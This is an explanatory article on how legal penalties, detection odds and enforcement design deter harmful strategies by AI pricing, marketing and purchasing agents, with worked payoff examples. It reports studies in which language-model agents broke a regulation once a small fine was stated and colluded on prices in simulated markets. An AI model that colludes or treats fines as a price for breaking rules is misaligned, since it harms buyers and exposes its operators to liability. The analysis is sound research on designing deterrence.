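# Can legal penalties make harmful AI strategies unprofitable? The game theory of deterrence and its limits

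## What it means to add a legal penalty to an agent's payoffs

Deterrence is the use of threats of punishment to discourage an act before anyone commits it. Economists who study law treat it largely as a calculation in which a penalty lowers the value of a forbidden act to whoever is considering it, and a large enough reduction makes the act unprofitable. Most of the theory was about people and firms, but it now also has to cover AI agents, software systems that set prices, choose suppliers and negotiate for the companies that run them, often against other such systems. Some of the strategies available to these systems make money at other people's expense. Whether a legal penalty makes such a strategy unprofitable can depend on what the other agents do, so the calculation requires game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several parties.

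### Two sellers and their prices

A game consists of a set of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes for an agent, net of any penalty the agent expects. Payoffs here must also measure how much better one outcome is than another, as profits in money do, because an expected penalty is a probability multiplied by an amount. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that expected values only make sense with payoffs of this kind.

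Suppose two AI agents sell the same product for rival companies. In each period, each agent either competes on price or keeps its price high. Each cell gives agent A's profit first, then agent B's.

| | B competes | B holds its price high |
|---|---|---|
| **A competes** | 10, 10 | 20, 5 |
| **A holds its price high** | 5, 20 | 15, 15 |

Charging high prices is the harmful strategy in this game. Buyers pay for the sellers' extra profit, and the law forbids the arrangement or could forbid it.

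An agent's best response is the strategy that earns it the most against a given choice by the other side. Competing is A's best response to either choice by B, since it earns A 20 instead of 15 if B holds its price high and 10 instead of 5 if B competes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, if players may randomize. Nash also observed that no equilibrium can include a strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Holding the price high is such a strategy here, so in the only equilibrium of a single round, both agents compete and each earns 10.

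Both agents would rather earn 15 than 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. Buyers benefit from the dilemma, and if the agents met only once, a penalty would be unnecessary. But when the same agents meet repeatedly, they can answer an undercut with a price war. Coordination can then hold, and each agent earns 15 per period instead of the 10 it would earn under competition. The difference of 5 per period is the collusive rent.

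At an equilibrium, self-interested agents have no reason to change their strategies, but this does not imply that agents who learn by trial and error will reach it. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved an impossibility result for every adjustment process that meets minimal requirements. They conclude that Nash equilibrium is a "fundamentally incomplete description" of where agents may end up in the long run.

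### Becker's offender

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) proposed that lawbreakers have the same basic motivation as everyone else and differ only in their benefits and costs. In his model, a person commits an offense if its expected utility (roughly, its average value to them, given the probability of each outcome) exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion as well as murder, and said it did not require perfect knowledge or very fast calculation.

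Let Y be the income from the offense, f the punishment converted into money, and p the probability of conviction. With probability p the offender ends up with Y − f, and otherwise with Y. If U measures how much the offender values an income, then

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Now take someone who is indifferent to risk, for whom a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 5. For this person U is just the amount of money, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. If lawful activity would have brought in Y₀, the offense pays whenever Y − pf is greater than Y₀. Write g for the gain, Y − Y₀, and F for the sanction, and the offense stops paying when

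p × F ≥ g.

The left side of this deterrence condition is the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection times the size of the sanction as the agent values it. If the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent, so anyone setting a real fine would want it somewhat higher.

For the pricing agents, the gain from colluding, g, is 5. If the authorities detect and sanction collusion with probability 0.1, the sanction on each agent has to be at least 5 / 0.1 = 50. At 50, colluding yields 15 − 0.1 × 50 = 10 on average, the same as competing. At 40, it yields 11, which is still more than competing. With a fine of 5, which looks fair because it equals the agent's gain, colluding yields 14.5.

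The sanction of 50 is for each period of collusion. Suppose the agents hold prices high for twelve periods and the chance that anyone ever finds out is 0.1. Each agent gains 60, so the sanction for the whole episode has to reach 600. A flat fine of 50 would have an expected cost of 5, compared with the gain of 60.

Because F must be at least g / p, the required penalty rises sharply when detection is rare. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) derives the same ratio in a model where operators of AI agents can misreport their type to an insurer. A large gain that is easy to detect can need a smaller penalty than a moderate gain that is rarely detected. A gain of 20 with a detection probability of 0.5 needs a penalty of 40, while a gain of 5 with a detection probability of 0.05 needs 100. As p approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit, so the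 insurer must either verify better or accept that no financial penalty covers the remaining risk.

A risk-neutral agent responds only to the product of the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty, so a 0.1 chance of paying 50 deters it exactly as well as a 0.5 chance of paying 10. Detection uses police, judges and juries, whereas a fine only transfers money, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to detect very few and fine those few enormous amounts. Agents that dislike risk respond more to a larger fine than to a proportionate increase in the chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of agents that like risk. Judges have long held that certainty deters better than severity, which in Becker's model would mean that offenders, on balance, prefer risk.

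Becker asked how many offenses a society should tolerate, given the harm they cause and the cost of preventing them, rather than how to abolish them. The deterrence condition addresses the narrower question of how large a penalty must be to make a given violation unprofitable.

It also assumes that a law-abiding agent pays no penalty. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), which studies parties that jointly train a model while each keeps its own data, writes the payoff as V − αD, where V is the payoff before penalties, D the expected rate of detected violations and α the weight of the sanction. If the harmful act and its lawful alternative have the same D, no value of α can change which has the higher payoff. In the pricing example, if the authority fines competing agents as often as colluding ones, the fine of 50 costs both an average of 5. Collusion then yields 10 and competition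 5, so the rent from collusion is still 5.

### Three routes to an AI system's behavior

Becker's offender is a single person who makes the choice, keeps the gain and pays the fine. When a company uses an AI model to set prices, the model makes the choice, but the company keeps the profit and is liable in court. A legal penalty can affect the model's behavior through a fine on the company, a statement of the penalty in the model's instructions, or a penalty term in its training reward. The condition p × F ≥ g, meaning that the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain, can be written for all three, but it is a different empirical claim in each case.

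The usual legal way to add a penalty is to fine the company. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the purpose of sanctions much as Becker would, as making the expected payoff from collusion lower than the payoff from compliance. It gives three examples. The European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros in 2016 for a long-running price cartel, and in 2025 it fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined 329 million euros. An Australian court fined the waste company Bingo Industries AU$30 million, and its former chief executive received a personal fine and a five-year ban on managing corporations.

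Here the inequality predicts that a company facing a large enough expected penalty will retrain its pricing agent, supervise it or switch it off. The agent itself need not represent the law. The prediction assumes that the company knows what its agent is doing and can change it, and neither is certain. As Idowu and colleagues point out, investigators of human cartels can trace a decision to a person, but it is extraordinarily hard to say which parts of a network or which training episodes produced a collusive outcome. A company may then be fined for behavior that nobody there programmed.

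A company can also tell the model about the penalty in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user's request. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) did this with twelve language models acting as purchasing assistants, for a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The cheapest vendor with the required certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. One version of the prompt called an audit "unlikely" and set the fine at $2,400. Because that fine only equals the saving, violation pays on average unless detection is certain. With the study's larger fines, $4,800 and $7,200, violation stops paying on average once the probability of detection reaches one half and one third respectively, but the prompts described audits only as "possible" or "likely" and gave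 no probabilities.

On this route no money changes hands, and the inequality becomes a claim that a model that reads about the fine will choose as if it had subtracted the expected penalty from the company's savings. Adding a fine can instead reduce compliance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied in 100% of trials when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, but in 34% when the prompt added the small fine. Okamoto and colleagues interpret such drops as a prohibition turning into a price. Becker's condition can't explain this drop, because the fine raised the expected penalty above zero, and under that condition a larger expected penalty can never make violation more attractive.

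Stating a rule and enforcing it can also have different effects. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run firms in a simulated market. Banning collusion in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. When they instead used a system that attached sanctions to evidence of coordination, severe collusion occurred in 5.6% of runs, compared with 50% with no governance. A designer who tests only the wording of a prompt therefore learns little about what enforced sanctions would do.

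The remaining route runs through training. Developers train many systems by reinforcement, scoring what the system does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent, and they can subtract a penalty from the score. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from Becker and define a "deterrence margin" for a model whose answers an auditor sometimes checks:

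margin = p_audit × (r_A − r_M) − Ω.

Here r_A is the reward for good behavior, r_M is the lower reward for misbehavior that the auditor catches, and Ω is the model's extra gain from misbehaving. The margin is positive exactly when Becker's expected penalty exceeds the gain, with r_A − r_M replacing F and Ω replacing g. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" to mean only that training raises the probability of a behavior. The model need not reason about rewards.

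So the inequality is now a claim about learning, that a large enough penalty should make the behavior rarer as training goes on. The detection probability, p, also changes meaning. A developer who can see every price in a simulated market has a p of 1 and needs to subtract only a little more than 5 for each period of collusion, whereas the legal fine had to be 50. The legal fine enters the calculation only if the developer includes it.

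### What the condition takes for granted

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys many complications to the basic theory, including errors, imperfect knowledge of the sanction, the relation between principals and their agents, and the cost of observing an offender's wealth. For AI agents, the theory depends mainly on a few assumptions.

The condition holds p fixed while F varies, but detection depends on people who have their own incentives. The economist Kaushik Basu criticizes the traditional approach on the grounds that a statute is only "ink on paper" and changes nobody's payoffs unless officials act on it. A legislature also cannot always choose p and F independently. In the model of *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a harsher expected punishment can narrow the range of feasible monitoring, and deterrence may fall as a result.

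The sanction must also be collectable. If a company has assets of only 20 and faces a fine of 50 with probability 0.1, its expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is less than the rent of 5. Raising the fine to 5,000 doesn't change this, because the company can't pay more than 20. Deterring it would require a detection probability of at least 0.25, since 0.25 × 20 = 5.

F is the sanction as the agent values it, which can differ greatly from the amount in the judgment. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales may discount a fine that arrives in five years, and it is doubtful whether an AI system values money at all.

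Finally, the condition treats the violation as something one agent can choose alone. Basu illustrates the traditional view with a prisoner's dilemma in which the antisocial act earns a player 1 more than the alternative, whatever the other player does. A fine of 2 on that act makes it the worse choice in every case, so neither player needs to consider what the other will do. The pricing agents, by contrast, each gain 5 from high prices only if the rival also keeps its price high. An agent that keeps its price high alone earns 5 instead of 10, so it loses money even without a fine. Becker treated undercutting as an "offense" against the collusion that the colluding firms must detect and punish at their own expense. Two agents that sustain high prices are already threatening to punish each other for undercutting, and those threats work against the legal fine.

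## How to work out whether a penalty changes the equilibrium

The threat of a price war only works between agents that expect to meet again. Agents that meet once weigh only the payoffs of that encounter, so anyone who knows those payoffs can calculate what a legal penalty would change.

You can work out whether a penalty changes the equilibrium by writing out the payoff matrix as it would be without the law, subtracting the expected penalty, x, from an agent's payoff in every cell where that agent violates, and finding the equilibria again. A fine of 15 with a 0.1 chance of detection gives an x of 1.5. Checking only whether one agent would still want to violate is not enough, because a penalty can make universal compliance an equilibrium while universal violation remains one too.

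### Two agents, two thresholds

Suppose two companies sell through the same website, and each uses an AI agent for its marketing. Either agent can post fake reviews of its own company's product, which the law forbids. Fake reviews hurt the rival by taking away its customers, whereas an agent that held its price high helped its rival. An agent earns T if it alone posts fake reviews, R if neither agent does, P if both do, and S if only its rival does. With T > R > P > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so without a penalty both agents post fake reviews and earn P.

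A penalty of x reduces T to T − x and P to P − x, and leaves R and S unchanged. Without the penalty, an agent gains T − R by violating if its rival complies, and P − S if its rival violates. Mutual compliance is a Nash equilibrium once x is at least T − R, because neither agent can then gain by violating alone. An agent whose rival violates prefers to comply only if x exceeds P − S. Violating is strictly dominated, meaning that it does worse whatever the rival does, only when x exceeds both gains.

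In Basu's prisoner's dilemma, both gains from defecting were 1, so a fine of 2 made defection unprofitable. When the gains differ, a middle range of penalties exceeds the smaller gain but not the larger one.

Take sellers of phone cases, with T, R, P and S equal to 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cheating an honest rival gains 2, and answering a cheat gains only 1. With an x of 1.5 the matrix becomes (A's payoff first):

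| Phone cases, x = 1.5 | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| **A violates** | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

The fine is large enough that mutual violation is no longer an equilibrium, but too small to make mutual compliance one. If the agents don't randomize, the only equilibria have one agent violating and the other complying, and this holds for any x between 1 and 2. Before the fine, both agents violated and earned 1 each. Now the violator earns 3.5 after paying its expected fine, because the fine deters its competitor, and the complying agent earns 0. Each company would prefer to be the violator, and the matrix doesn't determine which one will be. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomize, each violating with probability 2 − x, which is one half here.

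In the hotel example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0. An agent gains only 1 by cheating when its rival is honest (4 instead of 3), but 2 by cheating when its rival also cheats (2 instead of 0), because a hotel with honest reviews loses nearly all its bookings when it competes with one that has fake reviews.

| Hotels, x = 1.5 | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
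| **A violates** | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The same fine now leaves two equilibria in which both agents do the same thing. If both comply, neither gains by violating. If both violate, each earns 0.5 and would earn 0 by complying alone, so neither stops. A regulator who introduces this fine in a market already full of fake reviews could therefore collect it for years without changing anyone's behavior, while the same fine in a new market might keep everyone honest. An agent that doesn't know what its rival will do should comply only if it puts the chance of a violation below x − 1, which is again one half.

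For a penalty in the middle range, behavior depends on the payoffs and also on history, expectations, or which agent moves first. A developer who tests a hotel's agent only against compliant partners will see it comply at x = 1.5 and may conclude that the fine works. In the phone-case market, a developer could make the same mistake by testing the agent only against partners that violate.

A penalty above 2 avoids the problem in both markets. At a detection probability of 0.1, that means a fine above 20. For the hotels, a regulator could also set x above 2 until both agents switch to compliance, then return it to 1.5. That would not work for phone cases, where mutual compliance is not an equilibrium at 1.5.

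### When there are more violators than the authority can catch

In both markets, x was the same whatever the rival did. An authority with a fixed staff cannot keep x constant, because each additional violator lowers the chance that it catches any particular one. There can then be two equilibria, even if the gain from violating does not depend on what others do.

Suppose 100 agents can each gain 1 by violating a rule, the fine is 5, and the authority can catch 10 violators per period. Assume it always uses its full capacity, which ignores inspectors' incentive to save effort. If v agents violate, and v is at least 10, each faces a detection probability of 10/v and an expected penalty of 50/v. If nobody else violates, a lone violator is certain to pay 5 for a gain of 1, so universal compliance is an equilibrium. If everyone violates, the expected penalty is 0.5, less than the gain, so universal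 violation is also an equilibrium.

The tipping point is 50 violators, where the expected penalty equals the gain. Below 50, the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so violators drop out, and each one that leaves raises the risk for those who remain. Above 50, the gain exceeds the expected penalty, so more actors start violating, and each one that joins lowers the risk for the rest. In general, the tipping point is the number of violators the authority can catch, times the fine, divided by the gain.

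There is little reason to expect agents to reach the lawful equilibrium on their own. Both hotels preferred compliance, but here each agent nets 0.5 on average when everyone violates and 0 when everyone complies. Agents that can anticipate or influence one another therefore have a reason to settle on violation.

The public policy scholar Mark Kleiman called this problem enforcement swamping. In *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), he compared offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) argued in *The dynamics of deterrence* that a higher probability of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment the authority inflicts, by tipping a group from its high-violation equilibrium to its low-violation one. In the example with 100 agents, an authority that can catch 10 fines 10 agents per period and deters nobody. If it can catch 21, the expected penalty is at least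 1.05 even when everyone violates, so nobody violates and the authority fines nobody. Once everyone complies, the authority can reduce its capacity to 10, which is enough to preserve compliance.

Rewards can help at the start. *First carrot, then stick* models a large population with a fixed incentive budget per head. The budget is spent on rewarding compliers while they are few, then on punishing violators once they are few. Because the money is always concentrated on the smaller group, its effect on each member is large. A large enough budget makes universal violation unstable and universal compliance stable. Paying 51 of the 100 agents 1 each to comply for a single period would leave at most 49 violators, just below the tipping point.

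The choice of equilibrium also affects how an authority should grade its penalties. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) models two potential offenders who each choose between no crime, a moderate crime and a severe one. The authority can investigate only one of them, and picks whichever looks more suspicious. Suppose both crimes carry the maximum penalty of 10, and the chance of investigation is 0.9 for someone who alone commits the severe crime but 0.5 if both do. If the severe crime is worth between 5 and 9 to each offender, there is one equilibrium in which neither commits a crime and another in which both commit the severe one.

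Lowering the penalty for the moderate crime creates marginal deterrence, an extra penalty for choosing the severe crime instead. This draws some people away from severe crime but also tempts some who would otherwise have committed no crime. Bond and Hagerty prove that some reduction is always worthwhile if offenders play the high-crime equilibrium. If they play the low-crime one, the maximum penalty for both crimes is often better. A legislature therefore needs to know which equilibrium offenders are playing before it decides whether to reduce penalties for moderate crimes.

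### Announcing who comes first

An authority that cannot expand its capacity can still concentrate it. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman's Volokh Conspiracy blog post about his work with Kilmer, explains how using two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the authority can punish only one violator per round. Al chooses first. If Al violates, Bob can violate too and face a 50% chance of paying $15. His expected cost is then $7.50, less than the $10 cost of complying. Al foresees this, so both violate.

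Now suppose the authority announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al complies because violating would certainly cost him $15. If Bob violated, he would then be the only violator and would certainly be punished, so he complies too. Both comply even though the authority has no more capacity than before, and it punishes no one.

The same order works for the 100 agents. If the authority numbers them and promises to fine violators in numerical order, agents 1 to 10 are certain to be fined if they violate. Once they comply, agents 11 to 20 are in the same position, and so on to 100. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, proved a similar result for tax collection. In their model an agency can offer taxpayers a settlement, but it can audit only a fraction of those who refuse, and an audit recovers no more than the tax owed. If everyone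 owes 100 and the agency can audit a tenth of them at random, there is one equilibrium in which all taxpayers agree to pay close to 100 and another in which they refuse to pay more than 10. If everyone knows the audit order in advance, only the high-payment equilibrium survives, in theory even when the agency has the capacity for just one audit.

That argument fails if some agents can't comply, because they use up audit capacity and leave less for everyone ranked below them. Chassang and colleagues show that in a large population where the agency can audit a share α and a share q is unable to pay, the ranking secures compliance only from roughly its first α/q.

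When some agents cannot comply, an announced order can be worse than random enforcement. Scaled up, the earlier example has 10,000 agents and an authority that can catch 1,000 of them. If 2,000 of the agents cannot comply, random enforcement has an equilibrium in which only those 2,000 violate. A violator then faces a detection probability of one half and an expected penalty of 2.5, so everyone who can comply does. Under a fixed order, the first 5,000 or so comply if they can, but the 1,000 among them who cannot use up the authority's capacity. The agents further down face almost no risk of a penalty, so they violate too, which brings the total to about 6,000. An announced order protects against universal violation, but it can also rule out a better equilibrium that the group might have maintained without it.

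Chassang and colleagues tested the idea with 800 online participants in groups of ten. Each owed 100 points and could settle for between 80 and 92. Two players in each group were unable to settle, and there was capacity for two audits, so the theory predicted that almost everyone else would settle if the audit order was known. Only 54.4% did, compared with 47.7% under random audits. The rate rose to 66.6% when players also saw their current place in the queue, updated as others settled. The theory assumes that players work through many rounds of "if they comply, then I should too", and the live ranking reduced how much of this reasoning they had to do. Under random audits, most groups fell between the high-compliance and low-compliance equilibria instead of reaching one or the other.

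*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports a trial of the method with 13,432 people who were late with their property tax in a district of Lima, Peru. The city could garnish only a limited number of people, meaning seize money from their bank accounts. In the control group, it sent legal warnings to most late payers and later garnished some of them. In the treatment group, it told only the 400 top-ranked people that it would garnish them if they missed a deadline of about six weeks, and it refilled the list every week as people paid. Over five months, the new method collected 9.2% more, or 7.5% more after a correction for a few very large payments, with almost the same number of garnishments (533, compared with 531 in the control group).

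The Lima data also show where real people depart from the model. Taxpayers took time to react, so threatening very few at once left capacity idle. Telling people that they were in the lowest priority group slightly reduced their repayment. Legal warnings had a large effect even though the city seldom acted on them, which is hard to explain if taxpayers estimated their risk correctly. Neither experiment included AI agents. A software agent could receive its current rank at almost no cost, but it is not known whether it would reason through the queue any better than people did.

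### Promises that cost nothing

Promised payments can change a payoff matrix, just as fines can. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) considered an outside party that can't fine anyone, forbid anything or change the rules, but that all the players trust to pay what it promises. They asked how much this party would have to spend to make a chosen outcome the only reasonable one, meaning that every other strategy is dominated.

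The answer is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by departing from the chosen outcome while the others stick to it. If the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, the sum is zero. The outsider still has to make promises, but it can attach them to situations that will not arise.

In their example, two agents choose between a fast service and a slow one. An agent earns 6 if it is alone on the fast service and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. Sharing a service halves the payoff. The outsider promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast service, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 is now better off on the fast service and agent 2 on the slow one, whatever the other does, so they choose different services and the outsider pays nothing.

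This method can work for the hotels in the middle range. At x = 1.5, both agents may be violating only because each would lose 0.5 by complying alone. Suppose the regulator promises a payment of 1 to any agent that complies while its rival violates. Against a violator, complying then earns 1 and violating earns 0.5. Against a complier, complying earns 3 and violating earns 2.5. Violating is now dominated, so both agents comply and the regulator never pays. With phone cases the method costs money, because mutual compliance is not yet an equilibrium at x = 1.5. Each agent still gains 0.5 by violating when its rival complies, so the regulator would have to pay a total of 1 every time both comply. Raising the fine is probably simpler.

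Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider sees what every agent does and that the agents believe its promises. Both assumptions are hard to meet when the conduct is illegal and therefore hidden. If an agent sees only a 0.4 chance of receiving the promised payment of 1, the promise is worth 0.4 to it and no longer covers the 0.5 it would lose. Large promises can encourage agents to collude. In the example of the two services, both agents could choose the fast one, collect the promised 10 and share it. Together they would have 16, compared with 10 if they behaved as the outsider intended. If agents can pay each other, the promise has to be small enough that they can't gain by colluding to collect it.

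### Sanctions that rise with each offense

A regulator often doesn't know T, R, P and S, so it can't tell whether a given fine falls in the middle range. One option is to start with a low sanction and raise it for each repeat offense. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives an example using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail. If both players cooperate, they serve 1 year each, and if both defect, they serve 2 each. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other player serves 3. Harré adds a penalty of λk years for defecting, where k is the player's number of past defections and λ sets the severity.

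Defecting saves one year whatever the other player does, so both thresholds are 1 and there is no range between them. Once λk exceeds 1, defecting is a dominated strategy. Because the count starts at zero, the first offense carries no penalty, which allows a mistake to be forgiven.

The hotel game does have a middle range. With λ = 0.75 and certain detection, the scheme sets penalties of 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 for successive violations. Two agents that consider only the current round, and expect each other to go on as before, violate three times each. The third penalty, 1.5, falls in the middle range, where under a constant fine they would have kept violating. At 2.25 violating is dominated, so both stop. The regulator does not need to know the payoffs as long as it keeps raising the penalty.

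Detection matters a lot because an authority can only count the offenses it finds. With Harré's jail terms and λ still at 0.75, but a 0.1 chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.75 × k, which first exceeds 1 at the fourteenth detected offense. By then the player will have defected about 140 times on average.

Harré expects forward-looking agents, and AI systems in particular, to hold back sooner because they foresee the accumulating penalties. That is plausible for an agent that expects many more rounds, but the worked example does not show it. An agent that expects only one good opportunity has no reason to pass up its free first offense. Harré also suggests letting old offenses fade from the count, but if they fade far enough, the penalty drops below the threshold and violating becomes profitable again. A company can also replace an AI agent that has a bad record with a fresh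 copy, so the count would have to belong to the company.

### Agents that put a goal above any cost

All of these calculations assume that an agent will give up a gain if the penalty is high enough. *Hard and Soft Equilibria in Boolean Games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2014) studies agents that don't make this trade. Each player has a goal that is either met or not met, depending on everyone's choices. A player prefers any outcome that meets its goal to any that doesn't, and considers costs only when comparing outcomes that both meet the goal or both fail to. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that should save energy, but never at the expense of finishing its task.

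A tax can still influence such an agent when it has more than one way to succeed. Suppose a logistics agent must deliver a package by Friday, and a licensed courier costs 30 while an unlicensed one costs 20. An expected penalty of 11 for using the unlicensed courier makes the licensed one cheaper, so the agent switches. If only the unlicensed courier can arrive by Friday, the agent will use it however large the expected penalty is. In these games, taxes can remove equilibria but can't add one that wouldn't exist if every action were free. So if an agent can reach its goal only by breaking the law, no fine makes compliance an equilibrium.

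Harrenstein and colleagues call an equilibrium "hard" if it survives every possible set of costs. They prove that an equilibrium is hard only if every player with a choice to make reaches its goal and would lose it by changing its own choices. They regard this as good news, since hard equilibria are rare and satisfy everyone in the game.

However, the law often protects people who are not players in the game. Suppose two companies each instruct a pricing agent to keep the profit on every unit above a level that only high prices allow. Both agents reach their goals when both charge high prices, and either would fail by cutting its price, so high prices are a hard equilibrium. The buyers who pay those prices are not players, and a fine that the agents treat as a cost will not remove the equilibrium. The companies that wrote the instructions may still respond to the fine if they weigh it against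 their profits.

Changing the players or their goals can work where taxes fail. Harrenstein and colleagues show that merging several players into one, with all their goals and the sum of their costs, can eliminate hard equilibria. For example, if a factory that pollutes a fish farm's water merges with the farm, the combined company has to consider the fish. A later paper, *Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2017), gives a complete account of which mechanisms can make a chosen set of outcomes exactly the equilibria of such a game. For the logistics agent, the simpler change of redefining its goal would be enough. If the goal is a lawful delivery by Friday, hiring the unlicensed courier doesn't achieve it, so the agent has no reason to prefer that courier at any price.

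## How to set penalties against collusion in repeated dealings

When two pricing agents meet every period, each can punish the other in later periods for what it does in this one. In the running pricing game, each agent earns 10 per period if both compete and 15 if both keep prices high, and an agent that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 20. Suppose each agent keeps its price high until the other undercuts, then competes forever. An agent that undercuts earns 5 more in the current period than it would by keeping its price high, and 5 less in every later period.

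Whether that is worth it depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away gets a weight of δ², and so on, so a loss of 5 in every future period amounts to 5δ / (1 − δ) today. High prices hold if

5δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 5,

which requires a δ of at least 0.5. An agent that values the next period at less than half of this one will undercut, and a rival that expects this has no reason to keep its own price high.

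### What patient agents can sustain

The general result, called the folk theorem, is roughly that agents who are patient enough can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the pricing game that payoff is 10, because an agent that competes earns at least 10 whatever its rival does. Patient agents can therefore sustain constant high prices. They can also sustain taking turns to undercut each other, which earns each of them about 12.5 on average. Competing in every period is still an equilibrium too, so the theorem doesn't show that two agents will collude, only that their incentives don't rule it out.

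Dilip Abreu showed in 1988 that simple threats are enough to sustain collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes his construction, called a simple penal code, which has one path for normal play and one punishment path for each agent. If an agent alone departs from the current path, play switches to that agent's punishment path. If it departs from its own punishment, the punishment restarts. The code is an equilibrium if, at every point on every path, no agent would gain more by departing than it would lose from the resulting punishment. This must also hold for the agent carrying out the punishment, since a price war hurts both sides.

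Competing forever passes the test because neither agent gains by raising its price alone during a price war. It is also the harshest punishment available when there are only two prices, but real sellers can cut further. Suppose the agents can charge a third price so low that each earns 2, and an agent that alone backs out of this price war earns 5. If either agent undercuts, both charge this price for one period and then return to high prices. An undercutter gains 5 now and loses 13 next period, so high prices hold if 13δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.38. An agent that skips its punishment gains 3 but has to start it again the next period, which isn't worthwhile at that level of patience. A short, severe price war can therefore sustain collusion between agents too impatient for the threat of competing forever to deter undercutting.

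### What a penalty adds

Now let an authority impose an expected penalty of x on each agent for every period of collusion. An agent that undercuts still pays x for that period, because it was part of the arrangement until then. The penalty cuts the rent that the agent puts at risk from 5 to 5 − x per period, while the immediate gain from undercutting stays at 5. With the threat of competing forever, high prices hold if

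δ(5 − x) / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, or equivalently δ ≥ 5 / (10 − x).

Collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.625 at x = 2 and 0.83 at x = 4. At x = 5, the full rent, it requires a discount factor of 1, which no agent has. Collusion is then impossible because the agents would have nothing left to lose in a price war. At a detection probability of 0.1, reaching x = 5 takes a fine of 50 per period, the same as in the basic deterrence condition. A smaller penalty only raises the discount factor that collusion requires.

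How much a smaller penalty achieves depends on how patient the agents are. To stop collusion, x must exceed 1.67 when the agents' discount factor δ is 0.6, 4.44 when it is 0.9, and 4.95, almost the entire rent, when it is 0.99. For pricing software, δ depends mostly on the length of a period. If a company values profit a year away at 0.9 of profit today and changes its prices once a year, δ is 0.9. If it changes them every day, δ is about 0.9997, and an undercutter has only one day's advantage before its rival responds. Against software that reprices this fast, a penalty of half the rent, or even nine tenths, does very little to deter collusion.

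The Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, noted the same effect in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software. It observed that real-time price monitoring helps cartels police their members. But it also cited research finding that better demand forecasts make collusion harder, because they increase the temptation to undercut just when buyers are about to pay high prices. If a forecast raises the gain from undercutting in one period from 5 to 8, the agents need a discount factor of at least 8/13, or 0.62, to get through that period without a price war, even without a penalty.

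An authority can also delay retaliation. If a rival takes two periods to notice an undercut, the undercutter earns 20 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 5 / (10 − x). Without a penalty, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.71. With x = 2, it rises from 0.625 to 0.79. Idowu and colleagues give two examples. Sealed-bid auctions let a cartel member undercut without being noticed at once, and the European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing their future price intentions.

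The formula 5 / (10 − x) depends on two assumptions that a designer should check. The first is that agents keep colluding after they pay a fine. If a conviction ends the collusion for good, the agents also lose their future rent, so collusion requires a higher discount factor. With a detection probability of 0.1 and x = 2, the required factor rises from 0.625 to 0.69. The second assumption is that agents punish each other only by competing. If they use the brutal price war instead, the threshold is 5 / (13 − x), so at x = 4 collusion needs a discount factor of only 0.56 instead of 0.83. A regulator will rarely know which punishment a pair of agents will use. A penalty equal to the full rent is safer because it makes colluding no more profitable than competing, whatever punishment the agents threaten.

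### Rewarding the agent that breaks ranks

Most competition authorities now offer leniency, meaning immunity or a lower fine for a cartel member that confesses and provides evidence. With immunity, an agent that undercuts and reports the collusion in the same period keeps its 20 and escapes the penalty, while one that keeps colluding still expects to pay x. High prices now hold if δ ≥ (5 + x) / 10.

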